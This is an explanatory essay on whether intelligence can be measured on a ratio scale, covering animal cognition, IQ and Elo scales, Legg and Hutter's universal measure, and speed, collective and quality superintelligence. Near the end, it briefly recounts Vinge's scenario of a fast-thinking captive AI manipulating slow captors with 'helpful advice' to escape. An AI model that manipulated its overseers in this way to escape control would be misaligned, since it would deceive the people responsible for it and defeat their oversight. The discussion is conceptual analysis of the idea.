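|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | about 1,900 | 10.9 |
| Neurons in the cortex or mushroom bodies | about 1,300 | 10.4 |
| Tasks, counting each of Chaser's names | 334 | 8.4 |
| Tasks, counting fetching by name once | 1.33 | 0.4 |
| Speed of learning an odor, against a fast cockroach | at most 1 | 0 or fewer |

Each row clearly answers a narrow question. To get from any of these answers to "twice as intelligent", we would need a reason to think that intelligence consists of the quantity in that row and not one of the others.

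### Macphail's hypothesis

Even rankings are hard to establish, because an animal may fail a test for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. In 1985 the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence, in either degree or kind. On this view a dog is no smarter than a goldfish. Macphail argued that apparent differences come from "contextual variables", such as how well an animal can see the test or make the required movements, and how much it wants the reward. His hypothesis doesn't cover cockroaches, which are invertebrates.

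*Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) gives a good example. Experimenters trained monkeys on a long series of problems in which one of two objects hid a reward. After about 60 problems, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn which object to choose, and they were right 98 per cent of the time on the second. Rats reached only about 75 per cent after 78 problems, which seemed to confirm that monkeys are smarter. But rats don't see very well. When other researchers used smells instead of objects, rats improved much faster, and their performance rivaled the monkeys'.

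*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews another case, experiments in which an animal sees a picture and then has to pick the matching one from a pair. Monkeys could apply the matching rule to pictures they had never seen, and for years pigeons seemed unable to. But pigeons did as well as monkeys when they had to peck the first picture 20 times before the pair appeared and trained with three pictures instead of two. There are twelve possible arrangements with three pictures but only four with two, few enough for a pigeon to memorize without learning the rule.

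The hypothesis is very hard to refute because its defenders can always blame a failure on some variable that nobody has checked yet, and Macphail recognized that there is no complete list of such variables. It has still been useful in making researchers look for fairer tests. Fair tests are especially hard to design for a dog and a cockroach. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out that differences in senses and dexterity are even greater between vertebrates and invertebrates than between mammals and birds.

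Colombo and Scarf agree with Macphail that the vertebrates they reviewed show no differences of kind but, unlike him, think that species differ in degree, judged by how carefully experimenters must arrange conditions before the animals succeed. They also accept as fair a critic's objection that nobody can say whether quantitative differences exist without a definition of intelligence that allows a quantitative scale. Their own standard supports at most a rough ranking. It puts monkeys ahead of pigeons at matching pictures, because a monkey needs to respond to the first picture only once and a pigeon 20 times, but this doesn't make the monkey 20 times as intelligent.

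### General ability in animals

A single score would be more informative if animals that did well at one task usually did well at others. A 2020 meta-analysis by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues, which Kurzgesagt also quotes, combined 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals and found an average of only 0.185, far below the figure for the two SAT scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two animals at one task will also be better at another about 56 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than by chance. Poirier and colleagues concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak. The average correlation may be low partly because the tests are noisy, which lowers any correlation between them.

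Juliane Bräuer and colleagues gave an evolutionary reason to expect this in a 2020 paper. They argued that there is not "one cognition", because skills such as using tools or following a pointing finger evolve separately in response to particular pressures. After some 30,000 years of living with people, dogs are outstanding at social tasks, but they solve physical problems only about as well as other nonprimate mammals and birds. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools but don't beat related birds at other physical tasks. A dog and a crow are therefore harder to rank than a dog and a cockroach, because the dog and the crow each do something unusually well.

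### Whether bigger brains do new things

The fourth claim, that dogs and cockroaches differ in kind, doesn't follow from the difference in their brains. Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, argue that larger brains mostly contain more copies of the same circuits. The copies add precision, detail, storage and the capacity to do more in parallel, but are unlikely to produce the qualitative shifts in behavior people often expect. Modularity and the connections between circuits may matter more. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* notes that a large mammal's brain can be a million times the size of an insect's, yet the mammal's range of behaviors is not much bigger. As its title indicates, though, size does seem to make some difference among bees.

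There is some reason to doubt that fetching a thousand objects by name is a difference in kind, even though it looks like one. Conditioned salivation also once seemed limited to dogs and humans, until an experiment found it in cockroaches. Nautilus reports a more recent surprise in bumblebees, which have about a million neurons. They rolled a ball to a goal for a reward even when barriers hid the goal from view. Nobody should expect a cockroach to fetch objects, but to show that no cockroach could ever learn a name, we would need to know what its circuits can't do.

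### Animals in arguments about AI

Writers on AI often use animals to suggest how far intelligence could exceed ours. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that the difference isn't only speed, so a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still be less intelligent than a human. Hutter extrapolates from this that it is plausible that machines could be much more intelligent than humans. Such a ranking makes it seem unlikely that humans are exactly at the upper limit of intelligence, but it doesn't show how far above us that limit is. Hutter admits that he can't rule out that humans are already near the top.

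*How Smart Are Humans?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether humans are so much more intelligent than other animals. Humans have gone into space and orangutans haven't, but humans without language couldn't have done it either. The post suggests that we might be perhaps only 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates and owe the rest of our lead to language, a one-time gain that AI may not be able to repeat. The 1.5 has no unit, but the more important point, that a species' achievements are a poor guide to how intelligent its members are, doesn't depend on that number. A commenter replied that AI systems could repeat the gain, because copying a trained system passes on knowledge far better than teaching a student does.

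Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec drew well-known charts of computers rising from the level of an insect's brain toward that of a human brain. These charts plot computing power, so the ratios on them are meaningful. Hutter cites estimates, some based on counts of neurons and their connections, that a human brain performs between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. But the charts show growth in intelligence only if intelligence is proportional to computing power. If we placed animals on such a chart by neuron count, a computer at the human level would have to triple its power to match an elephant.

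### The mouse, the village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, makes the most explicit argument about distances. Scott Alexander examined it in an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Yudkowsky thinks that by any objective measure, such as neurons or the evolutionary work required, the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny, although people tend to imagine all four at roughly equal intervals. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, and ten more to reach the average person, might therefore overtake Einstein a day later.

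This argument can't work with a ranking alone. Alexander tried to measure the gaps with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans if measured as a ratio (5 versus 3), but smaller if measured as a difference (2 versus 5). Alexander did not know which measure to use. The quotient is also an unreliable guide to intelligence. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues note that an elephant scores about the same as a camel or a squirrel, and that capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, although work by Robert Deaner and colleagues indicates that the apes have greater cognitive abilities.

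Alexander then considered whether people's naive picture is right after all. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the distance from mouse to Einstein would then lie within the human range. An AI that reached 20 in its first five years and kept adding points at the same rate would need 45 more years to reach Einstein's score. If it instead doubled its score every five years, it would get from chimpanzee to Einstein in about 17 years. So whether we should compare differences or ratios depends on how AI progresses, which we can't learn from comparing animals.

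On the same scale, Chalmers's comparison with the mouse is ambiguous. To be as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the mouse, a machine needs a score of 390 if we compare differences and 4,000 if we compare ratios. Alexander's analogy with body size has the same ambiguity. He writes that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. That is true if we subtract their weights, but if we divide them, the whales are almost the same size and the elephant is vastly larger than the bacterium.

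Yudkowsky's argument, however, predicts how long machines take to cross the human range, which we can measure without a scale of intelligence. Alexander cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Progress in Go was also fairly gradual before the program AlphaGo. This is good evidence against the idea that machines always cross the human range almost at once. Several commenters suspected a biased sample, because people only hold contests between humans and computers in fields where both have a chance. Another replied that this explains why we find humans and computers close in ability, but not why computers take so long to cross the human range once they enter it.

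The time also depends on the method. One commenter pointed out that early chess programs searched through enormous numbers of moves, so even rapid growth in computing power let them look only slightly further ahead each year. AlphaGo wasted less time on bad moves and improved much faster. The fifty-year figure therefore describes one approach to one game, and a program that learned differently might cross the same range of human players far more quickly.

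## What doubling means on intelligence tests and in formal definitions

Neuron counts and learned tricks gave several incompatible ratios between a dog and a cockroach, but nobody designed them to measure intelligence. Psychologists and computer scientists have designed such measures for schoolchildren, chess players and machines of any kind. A doubling means something different on each of these measures and is meaningless on some.

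### Mental age

The French psychologist Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body and counting coins, and Binet compared each child with others of the same age. The psychologist William Stern later turned the comparison into a ratio, the intelligence quotient or IQ. As Legg and Hutter explain, Stern took the age at which a normal child does equally well on the test, divided it by the tested child's real age and multiplied by 100. A 10-year-old who does as well as a normal 12-year-old has an IQ of 120.

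Doubling has a definite meaning when IQ is a ratio of mental age to actual age. A six-year-old with an IQ of 200 does as well on the test as an average 12-year-old. But it doesn't follow that 12-year-olds are twice as intelligent as six-year-olds. If we calculated a "height quotient" in the same way, a six-year-old as tall as an average 12-year-old would score 200, but would be only about 30 per cent taller than the average six-year-old.

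Even the ratio between ages depends on when we start counting. A one-year-old who performs like a two-year-old has an IQ of 200 if we count from birth, but 157 if we count from conception.

The calculation doesn't work for adults because their test performance stops rising with age. A 40-year-old who does as well as an average 20-year-old would have an IQ of 50, despite being ordinary. A 20-year-old could never show an IQ of 200, because that would mean performing like an average 40-year-old, who does no better than an average 20-year-old. Legg and Hutter note that mental age never applied to adults, and that psychologists have now discredited the concept for children too.

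### Modern IQ scores

Modern IQ scores are based on rank and aren't quotients. *Clocking the Mind* (Jensen, 2006) describes how testers calculate them. They give the test to a large sample of people and work out what share of the sample each person outscored. They then find the point on a bell curve with the same share of the population below it, and express that point on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who outscores 84 per cent of people is one standard deviation above average and gets an IQ of 115.

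On an IQ test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 140 means outscoring about 99.6 per cent of people, and a score of 70 means outscoring about 2.3 per cent. We can't conclude that the first person is twice as intelligent as the second, because the mean and standard deviation are conventions. Legg and Hutter report that European tests commonly use a standard deviation of 25. With that standard deviation and the same mean, the two people would score about 167 and 50, a ratio of more than three to one.

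An IQ of zero doesn't mean no intelligence. On the bell curve, it is the score of the lowest person in about 76 billion, and an IQ of 200, twice the average, is equally rare at the top. There aren't enough humans for "this AI has an IQ of 200" to describe its rank among people. If everyone became twice as intelligent overnight, testers would set the average of a new sample to 100 again.

IQ may not even be an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in intelligence. It is one if intelligence follows a bell curve. But the bell shape of the scores is no evidence that intelligence does, since testers produce that shape, partly by choosing questions of suitable difficulty and partly by converting ranks into scores. Jensen gives two reasons to think the assumption plausible. Height and brain weight, which we can measure on ratio scales, roughly follow bell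 curves. Any quantity that is the sum of many small random influences also roughly follows one, and intelligence may be such a quantity if many genes and experiences contribute to it. Jensen grants that neither reason proves the assumption.

None of this matters much for the usual purposes of IQ tests. A college that wants to admit the most promising applicants needs only a ranking that predicts their grades. But it does matter when someone asks how fast a child's intelligence is growing, or whether ten-year-olds vary more in spelling than in arithmetic. Jensen thinks ordinary tests can't answer such questions. Legg and Hutter rejected IQ as a measure for machines for a related reason. An IQ is always relative to some group, and a group of machines would change every time engineers built better ones.

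### Thurstone's absolute zero

The psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to give intelligence a unit and a zero. He described the unit in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925). He assumed that intelligence roughly follows a bell curve within each age group, and used test questions as reference points to place different age groups on the same scale.

In an invented example, half of all eight-year-olds can answer an easy question, so it lies at their average. If 84 per cent of ten-year-olds can answer it, it lies one standard deviation below the ten-year-olds' average. A harder question, which 16 per cent of the eight-year-olds and 58 per cent of the ten-year-olds can answer, lies one standard deviation above the younger group's average and 0.2 standard deviations below the older group's. If the unit is the eight-year-olds' standard deviation, both questions fit only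 if the ten-year-olds' average is 1.25 units higher than the eight-year-olds' and the older group's standard deviation is 1.25 units.

In 1928 Thurstone added the zero. He had noticed that the spread of children's scores increases with age in a regular way. He extended this trend backward to where the spread would reach zero, and took that as zero intelligence. In the example, moving down 1.25 units, from the ten-year-olds' average to the eight-year-olds', reduces the spread from 1.25 to 1. At that rate, the spread reaches zero five units below the eight-year-olds' average. The eight-year-olds are then 5 units above zero and the ten-year-olds 6.25, which makes the ten-year-olds 1.25 times as intelligent.

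Jensen reports that, with real test results, this method places the zero point of intelligence in the last months of pregnancy. On this scale, a newborn has about a tenth of the intelligence of a ten-year-old, and a ten-year-old has about two thirds of the intelligence of a 20-year-old. Fewer than four doublings therefore separate a newborn from an adult.

This is a real attempt at a ratio scale, but its zero rests on weak assumptions. The members of a group can all have the same amount of a property without that amount being zero, just as new coins of the same type all weigh nearly the same. The ratios also depend on the assumption that intelligence follows a bell curve at each age. If we assumed instead that the logarithm of intelligence does, the same answers would fit just as well, but the ratios would be different.

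Jensen mainly objects that the method requires intelligence to be the same single thing from infancy to adulthood. A baby who follows a moving light and a ten-year-old who solves an analogy may not be showing different amounts of one ability. Bayley (1949), who studied a group of children from birth to 18, wanted a single test for that whole period, with units for directly comparing how fast children were growing. No such test existed, and Bayley thought the way intellectual abilities develop made one unlikely.

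### Reaction times

Jensen looked for a ratio scale in the time people take to respond to a signal. People do very simple tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on or choosing the right button out of several, and rarely need more than a second or two. Time has a true zero and equal units, so someone who responds in 300 milliseconds is twice as fast as someone who needs 600.

People with faster reactions also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Jensen cites a study by Ian Deary and Geoff Der which found that reaction times predicted age at death better than IQ did. After they accounted for reaction times, IQ was no longer significantly related to age at death. Jensen takes this as a sign that reaction times reflect something basic about the brain. However, *Jensen's reaction-time investigations of intelligence* (1984), a detailed review of his earlier studies, judged their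 conclusions unwarranted.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't mean that twice the speed is twice the intelligence. Foot length has a true zero, as speed does, and children with longer feet know more words because both increase with age. But a child whose feet are twice as long doesn't necessarily know twice as many words.

It is also unclear which part of the reaction time to count, since some of it is spent seeing the light and moving the finger rather than thinking. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Frans Donders tried to remove that part by subtracting the time for a simple reaction from the time for a choice. Suppose one person takes 200 milliseconds for the simple reaction and 300 for the choice, and another takes 250 and 400. The first is 1.33 times as fast at the whole choice task, but 1.5 times as fast at choosing. Critics of Donders replied that the parts of a reaction may not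 simply add up, in which case subtraction doesn't give the time for any mental step.

### The odds of answering a question

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch took a different approach, based on the chance of success. In his model, every person has an ability *a*, every test question has a difficulty *d*, and the odds that the person answers correctly are *a* to *d*, so the probability is *a*/(*a* + *d*).

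If Ann has an ability of 2 and Ben an ability of 1, Ann's odds of success are twice Ben's on every question, though the ratio between their success rates varies. On a question of difficulty 1, Ann succeeds 67 per cent of the time and Ben 50 per cent. On a question of difficulty 4, Ann succeeds 33 per cent of the time and Ben 20 per cent. So "Ann is twice as able as Ben" has a clear meaning in this model, and that meaning doesn't depend on which questions the tester chose or how anyone else did.

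One strength of the model is that test results can show it to be wrong. If Ann's odds of a correct answer were twice Ben's on easy questions and five times Ben's on hard ones, no single pair of abilities would fit. This can easily happen on a multiple-choice test with four options, where someone who knows nothing gets about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. According to Jensen, building a test of this general type takes a very large pool of questions and typically between 1,000 and 10,000 people.

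Jensen nevertheless says that such tests lack a true zero and are interval scales at best. This is because psychologists normally report the logarithm of ability. On that scale, doubling someone's ability adds the same amount wherever they start, and the zero is arbitrary. Undoing the logarithm gives a scale with a meaningful zero, the ability of someone who never answers correctly.

But describing doubled odds as doubled ability is still partly a convention. We could take the square root of every ability and difficulty, and square their ratio to get the odds. The model would make the same predictions, but doubling someone's ability would now quadruple their odds. If Ann has twice Ben's odds of answering any question on this test correctly, that is true on either scale, but whether she is "twice as able" depends on which scale we choose to call ability.

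### Elo ratings

If we replace the question with an opponent, Rasch's formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which is the basis of the Elo ratings used in chess. A player of strength *s* has an expected score of *s*/(*s* + *t*) against one of strength *t*, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, with constants chosen to make the ratings resemble those of an older system. The rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant, so doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points.

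1. The logarithm of 2 to base 10 is about 0.301, and 400 times 0.301 is about 120. So the player gains about 120 Elo points.
2. Against an opponent of the player's old strength, the ratio of strengths is now 2 to 1. The expected score is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds.

| Rating advantage | Ratio of strengths | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 120 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 241 | 4 | 0.800 |
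| 400 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 800 | 100 | 0.990 |
| 1,400 | about 3,160 | 0.9997 |

Doubling a rating is different from doubling strength. Going from 1400, a typical club player's rating, to 2800, about the level of a world champion, multiplies a player's strength by about 3,160, while going from 100 to 200 multiplies it by only 1.8. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any predictions, but the club player and the champion would then have 2400 and 3800, and the champion's rating would no longer be twice the club player's.

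A ratio of 3,160 means the club player should score about one point in every 3,160 games. Almost nobody has tested this directly, because players so far apart in rating rarely meet. Instead, the ratio is inferred from games between players with ratings in between. Seven steps of 200 points lead from 1400 to 2800, and at each step the stronger player should have odds of 3.16 to 1. A small error in the model at each step makes a large difference to the overall ratio. If the true odds were 3 to 1 at each step, it would be about 2,190.

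The ratio also applies only to a particular game and set of players. If two groups never play each other, the constant in one group's ratings is arbitrary relative to the other's, so comparing players across the groups is meaningless. In tic-tac-toe, two competent players always draw, so nobody can be much stronger than a competent player, however clever they are.

The ratio also depends on the length of the contest. Suppose a player wins two thirds of individual games against an opponent, with no draws. That player will win a best-of-three match 20 times in 27. Measured by the odds of winning, the player is twice as strong as the opponent in single games and about 2.9 times as strong in matches.

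A chess rating shows only strength at chess. Even within one game, the model assumes that players can be ranked on a single scale. If player A reliably beats B, B reliably beats C, and C reliably beats A, the model gives all three the same rating and predicts every result badly.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to every task at once. They imagine an agent acting in an environment, which responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. The best strategy, always guessing one, is right half the time, so even a perfect agent won't get the maximum reward in every environment.

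Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π),

where the sum is over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of complexity 11 has a weight of 1/2,048.

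Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

With three environments of complexity 1, 2 and 3, an agent that earns 0.4 in each scores 0.35, and an agent that earns 0.8 in each scores 0.70, twice as much. But an agent that earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 respectively also scores 0.70, although it does no better than the first agent in the most complex environment. "Twice as intelligent" on this measure means having twice the weighted total, which an agent can have without being twice as good in every environment.

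The weights give specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learning program that records which actions have worked scores higher. But according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), performance in environments of complexity 100 or less determines almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could become vastly better at very complex tasks without its score changing noticeably.

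No one can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness describe the measure as a theoretical definition that isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### A scale with a ceiling

No agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but its score still limits how many times intelligence can double on this scale. An agent with a quarter of AIXI's score can double at most twice, and one with more than half can't double at all.

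*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a natural way of choosing the weights that gives an agent acting at random a score of exactly one half. Every score is below 1, so not even AIXI would be twice as intelligent as the random agent.

The lowest score on the scale belongs to an agent that does everything it can to avoid rewards. Leike and Hutter observe that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because an agent has to know how to get rewards to avoid them consistently. The zero of the scale therefore can't represent an absence of intelligence. We could move the zero to the random agent's score, so that one agent could score twice or ten times as much as another, but the ratios would then depend on that choice.

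A different scale can also remove the ceiling. Hutter considers a chess world in which perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and replaces each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*). A program that improves from 0.8 to 0.9 gains 12.5 per cent on the original scale, but its score on the new scale doubles from 5 to 10. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because it makes an agent scoring 1 only a thousand times more intelligent than one scoring 0.001, not infinitely more. This argument appeals to intuition, but the new scale might well seem more intuitive for a program that halves its rate of mistakes.

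### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A chess environment could be described in a few bits in a language with a built-in command for chess, but might take thousands in another. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore requires a "reference machine", an idealized computer that fixes the language.

This choice can greatly change how much an environment counts, though for many other purposes it hardly matters. Any such computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes the complexity of an environment by at most a fixed number of bits. A change of ten bits is trivial in a program of a million bits, but because the weights depend exponentially on complexity, it can make an environment count 1,024 times as much.

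Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter later proved that without this restriction the effect has no limit. They describe an environment in which an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. They choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9 per cent of the total. An agent that begins with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that begins with the wrong action scores below 0.001. The first agent is therefore about a thousand times as intelligent as the second, but swapping heaven and hell reverses the ratio.

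They also proved that for any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to zero, and another on which an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. This is a mathematical version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that no set of weights is privileged.

A defender can reply that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Markus Müller tried to find out by examining how easily different machines can imitate each other, but proved that his method yields no answer. We could allow only machines that a standard computer can imitate with a short program, but then we would have to choose the standard computer.

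### Google DeepMind's continuum

Legg and Hutter both contributed to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about what might follow human-level AI. The paper uses the universal measure to describe a continuum. AGI, which it defines as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, is one point on that continuum. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is well above AGI, and AIXI is at the far end.

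They don't give a score for AGI or ASI, and say that their use of the measure is "not literal". They need only a continuum with a large gap between AGI and ASI. They also don't claim that a real system will move along it smoothly, since its abilities may be uneven, as Schneider also argued. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already.

To show how large the gap is, they use quantities with units. They describe an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. We can understand these ratios of people and years without knowing anyone's universal intelligence.

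The paper also warns that raising a system's score on the universal measure may take disproportionately large increases in computing power. Researchers have designed programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of it to make steady gains in score. Doubling the hardware would therefore fall far short of doubling the intelligence.

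### Optimization power

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed measuring how strongly an agent steers the future toward what it wants. We rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller that share, the more "optimization power" the agent has exerted. Yudkowsky measures this power in bits, and each additional bit means the share is half as large.

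An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2^10. An agent that exerts 20 bits has hit a target of one outcome in 1,048,576. Going from 10 to 20 bits doubles the number of bits but makes the target 1,024 times smaller. If we measure by the size of the target instead, one extra bit counts as a doubling because it halves the target.

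Bits have a meaningful zero, since an agent that ends up with the worst possible outcome has exerted none. An agent that picks blindly from a great many outcomes still averages about 1.4 bits, because it will sometimes be lucky. A single good outcome is weak evidence of skill. A lottery winner may have exerted more than 20 bits by this count, so we have to look at what an agent achieves over many attempts.

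The number of bits also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose an engineer picks the best of 1,024 workable designs for a bridge, which takes 10 bits. If the list also includes every way of arranging the same steel into a heap of scrap, it might have 1,048,576 entries, and the engineer has then exerted 20 bits by choosing the same bridge. We should use the same list to compare two engineers, but the ratio between them can still depend on which list we use. If one picks the best workable design and the other the 32nd best, they have exerted 10 and 5 bits on the short list, a ratio of two. On the long list they have exerted 20 and 15 bits, a ratio of 1.33, although the difference is still 5 bits.

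Optimization power measures results, and an agent with more money or time can get better results without being more intelligent. Yudkowsky therefore regards intelligence as optimization power relative to the resources used. This definition requires a way to add up the resources.

### Learning from less

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. Ord sums this up as capability per unit of input, where the input could be training data, built-in knowledge or computing power.

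A chess program with a world champion's rating isn't necessarily intelligent in this sense. Its programmers may have built the skill in, or it may have played far more games than a human could in a lifetime. A child who learns to play decently in a month has shown more intelligence, even though the program would win every game between them.

Suppose two programs learn a new game. The first reaches an average score of 80 after 1,000 practice games and the second after 500, so the second is twice as efficient. Unusually, we can calculate this ratio without knowing whether a score of 80 is twice as good as a score of 40, because we only compare how many games each program needed to reach the same score. If we replaced the scores with their logarithms, or with a simple ranking, the second program would still have needed half as many games.

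This works only if we compare the programs at the same level of skill. If we instead stop both after 500 games, when the first has reached 70 and the second 80, the second's score is only 1.14 times as high, and rescaling the scores would change that ratio. The result can also depend on which level we choose. To reach a score of 90, the first program might need 3,000 games and the second 2,500, which would make the second only 1.2 times as efficient.

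The ratio also depends on which input we count. If the second program does four times as much computing per game, it is twice as efficient with experience but only half as efficient with computing power. Built-in knowledge is harder to count because it doesn't come in games or hours. A program that already contains the skill needs no practice, so it would be infinitely efficient if we ignored what its programmers had put in. Chollet includes prior knowledge in the definition to avoid this, but a single overall ratio then requires a way to convert between knowledge, practice and computing power, as well as weights for the different skills.

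## Faster, more numerous or different in kind

A machine could exceed humans by a known factor in speed, memory or number of copies, because we can measure all three. People have long disagreed about whether this would make it more intelligent, or only quicker and more numerous. Many people who worry about superintelligence are also thinking of a machine with abilities that humans would lack however long they worked.

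### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three ways a mind could greatly exceed ours. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definition of a speed superintelligence, which "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

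Speed has a natural unit. A mind that runs twice as fast does the same work in half the time, and a speed of zero means no thinking at all. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom writes that a simulated brain running a million times faster than ours could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The ratio is clear when the same mind runs on faster hardware, because everything it does speeds up by the same factor. It is less clear when the minds differ. A calculator is faster than a human by one factor at multiplication and by another at square roots, so no single number describes how much faster it is.

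We can count copies too, but twice as many copies rarely do twice the work. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner. The gap grows with larger numbers. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 hours, and a team can divide up 90 of those hours but must do the other 10 in sequence. Ten copies of the researcher would finish in 19 hours and a thousand copies in just over 10, while one researcher working a thousand times as fast would finish in six minutes.

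The history of science may be an example. A commenter in the reading group counted significant advances using four lists, and reported that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by a similar factor. If the count is right, the extra scientists did not raise the total rate of major advances. The commenter blamed poor organization. Others replied that the easy discoveries were made first, and a physicist described this happening within a few years in research on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. If they are right, the extra scientists were useful, because progress would have slowed without them.

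Quality has no natural unit. *Superintelligence 5* compares intelligence to baking. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. We know what it means to bake twice as fast or twice as many, but "twice as good" requires some way to score cakes. The summary also points out that a mind's quality can improve in different ways, so it isn't obvious how to multiply it by a factor. Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals. It covers tasks that humans can't do in practice, including any they could do if they had unlimited time.

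Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for example, could use its extra centuries of thinking time to design a qualitatively better one, but nobody knows how fast it would have to be.

### The fast dog

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew a similar distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for something more, which he found hard to describe exactly. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

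Weak superhumanity could still be dangerous. Vinge also imagined a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have years to plan for every few minutes that passed for the captors, and could probably think of some "helpful advice" that would lead to an escape.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh used the dog to argue against an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Some people expect one partly because computer chips are faster than neurons and keep getting faster. Walsh replied that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He added that human intelligence also depends on other things, such as years of experience and training, which faster chips might not replace. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".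 Walsh did expect machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but not through runaway growth.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would get a higher IQ. This is true only up to a point. Suppose a test allows an hour for 60 puzzles. Someone solves 30 in the hour, could solve another 20 with more time, and could never solve the last 10. Enough extra speed raises this person's score from 30 to 50, and any further speed adds nothing. A dog that can't solve any of the puzzles scores zero at every speed. Walsh's argument, however, is about what a mind could do without a time limit.

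Yampolskiy also doubts that we know what the dog would do. Nobody has ever spent thousands of years training a dog, and a dog's brain is a neural network much like ours. He adds that some people who are missing most of their brain have nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain structures are less specialized than they seem. This is weak evidence about dogs, because the brain tissue these people still have is human. Yampolskiy concedes that this is speculation until someone can experiment on an accurately simulated dog.

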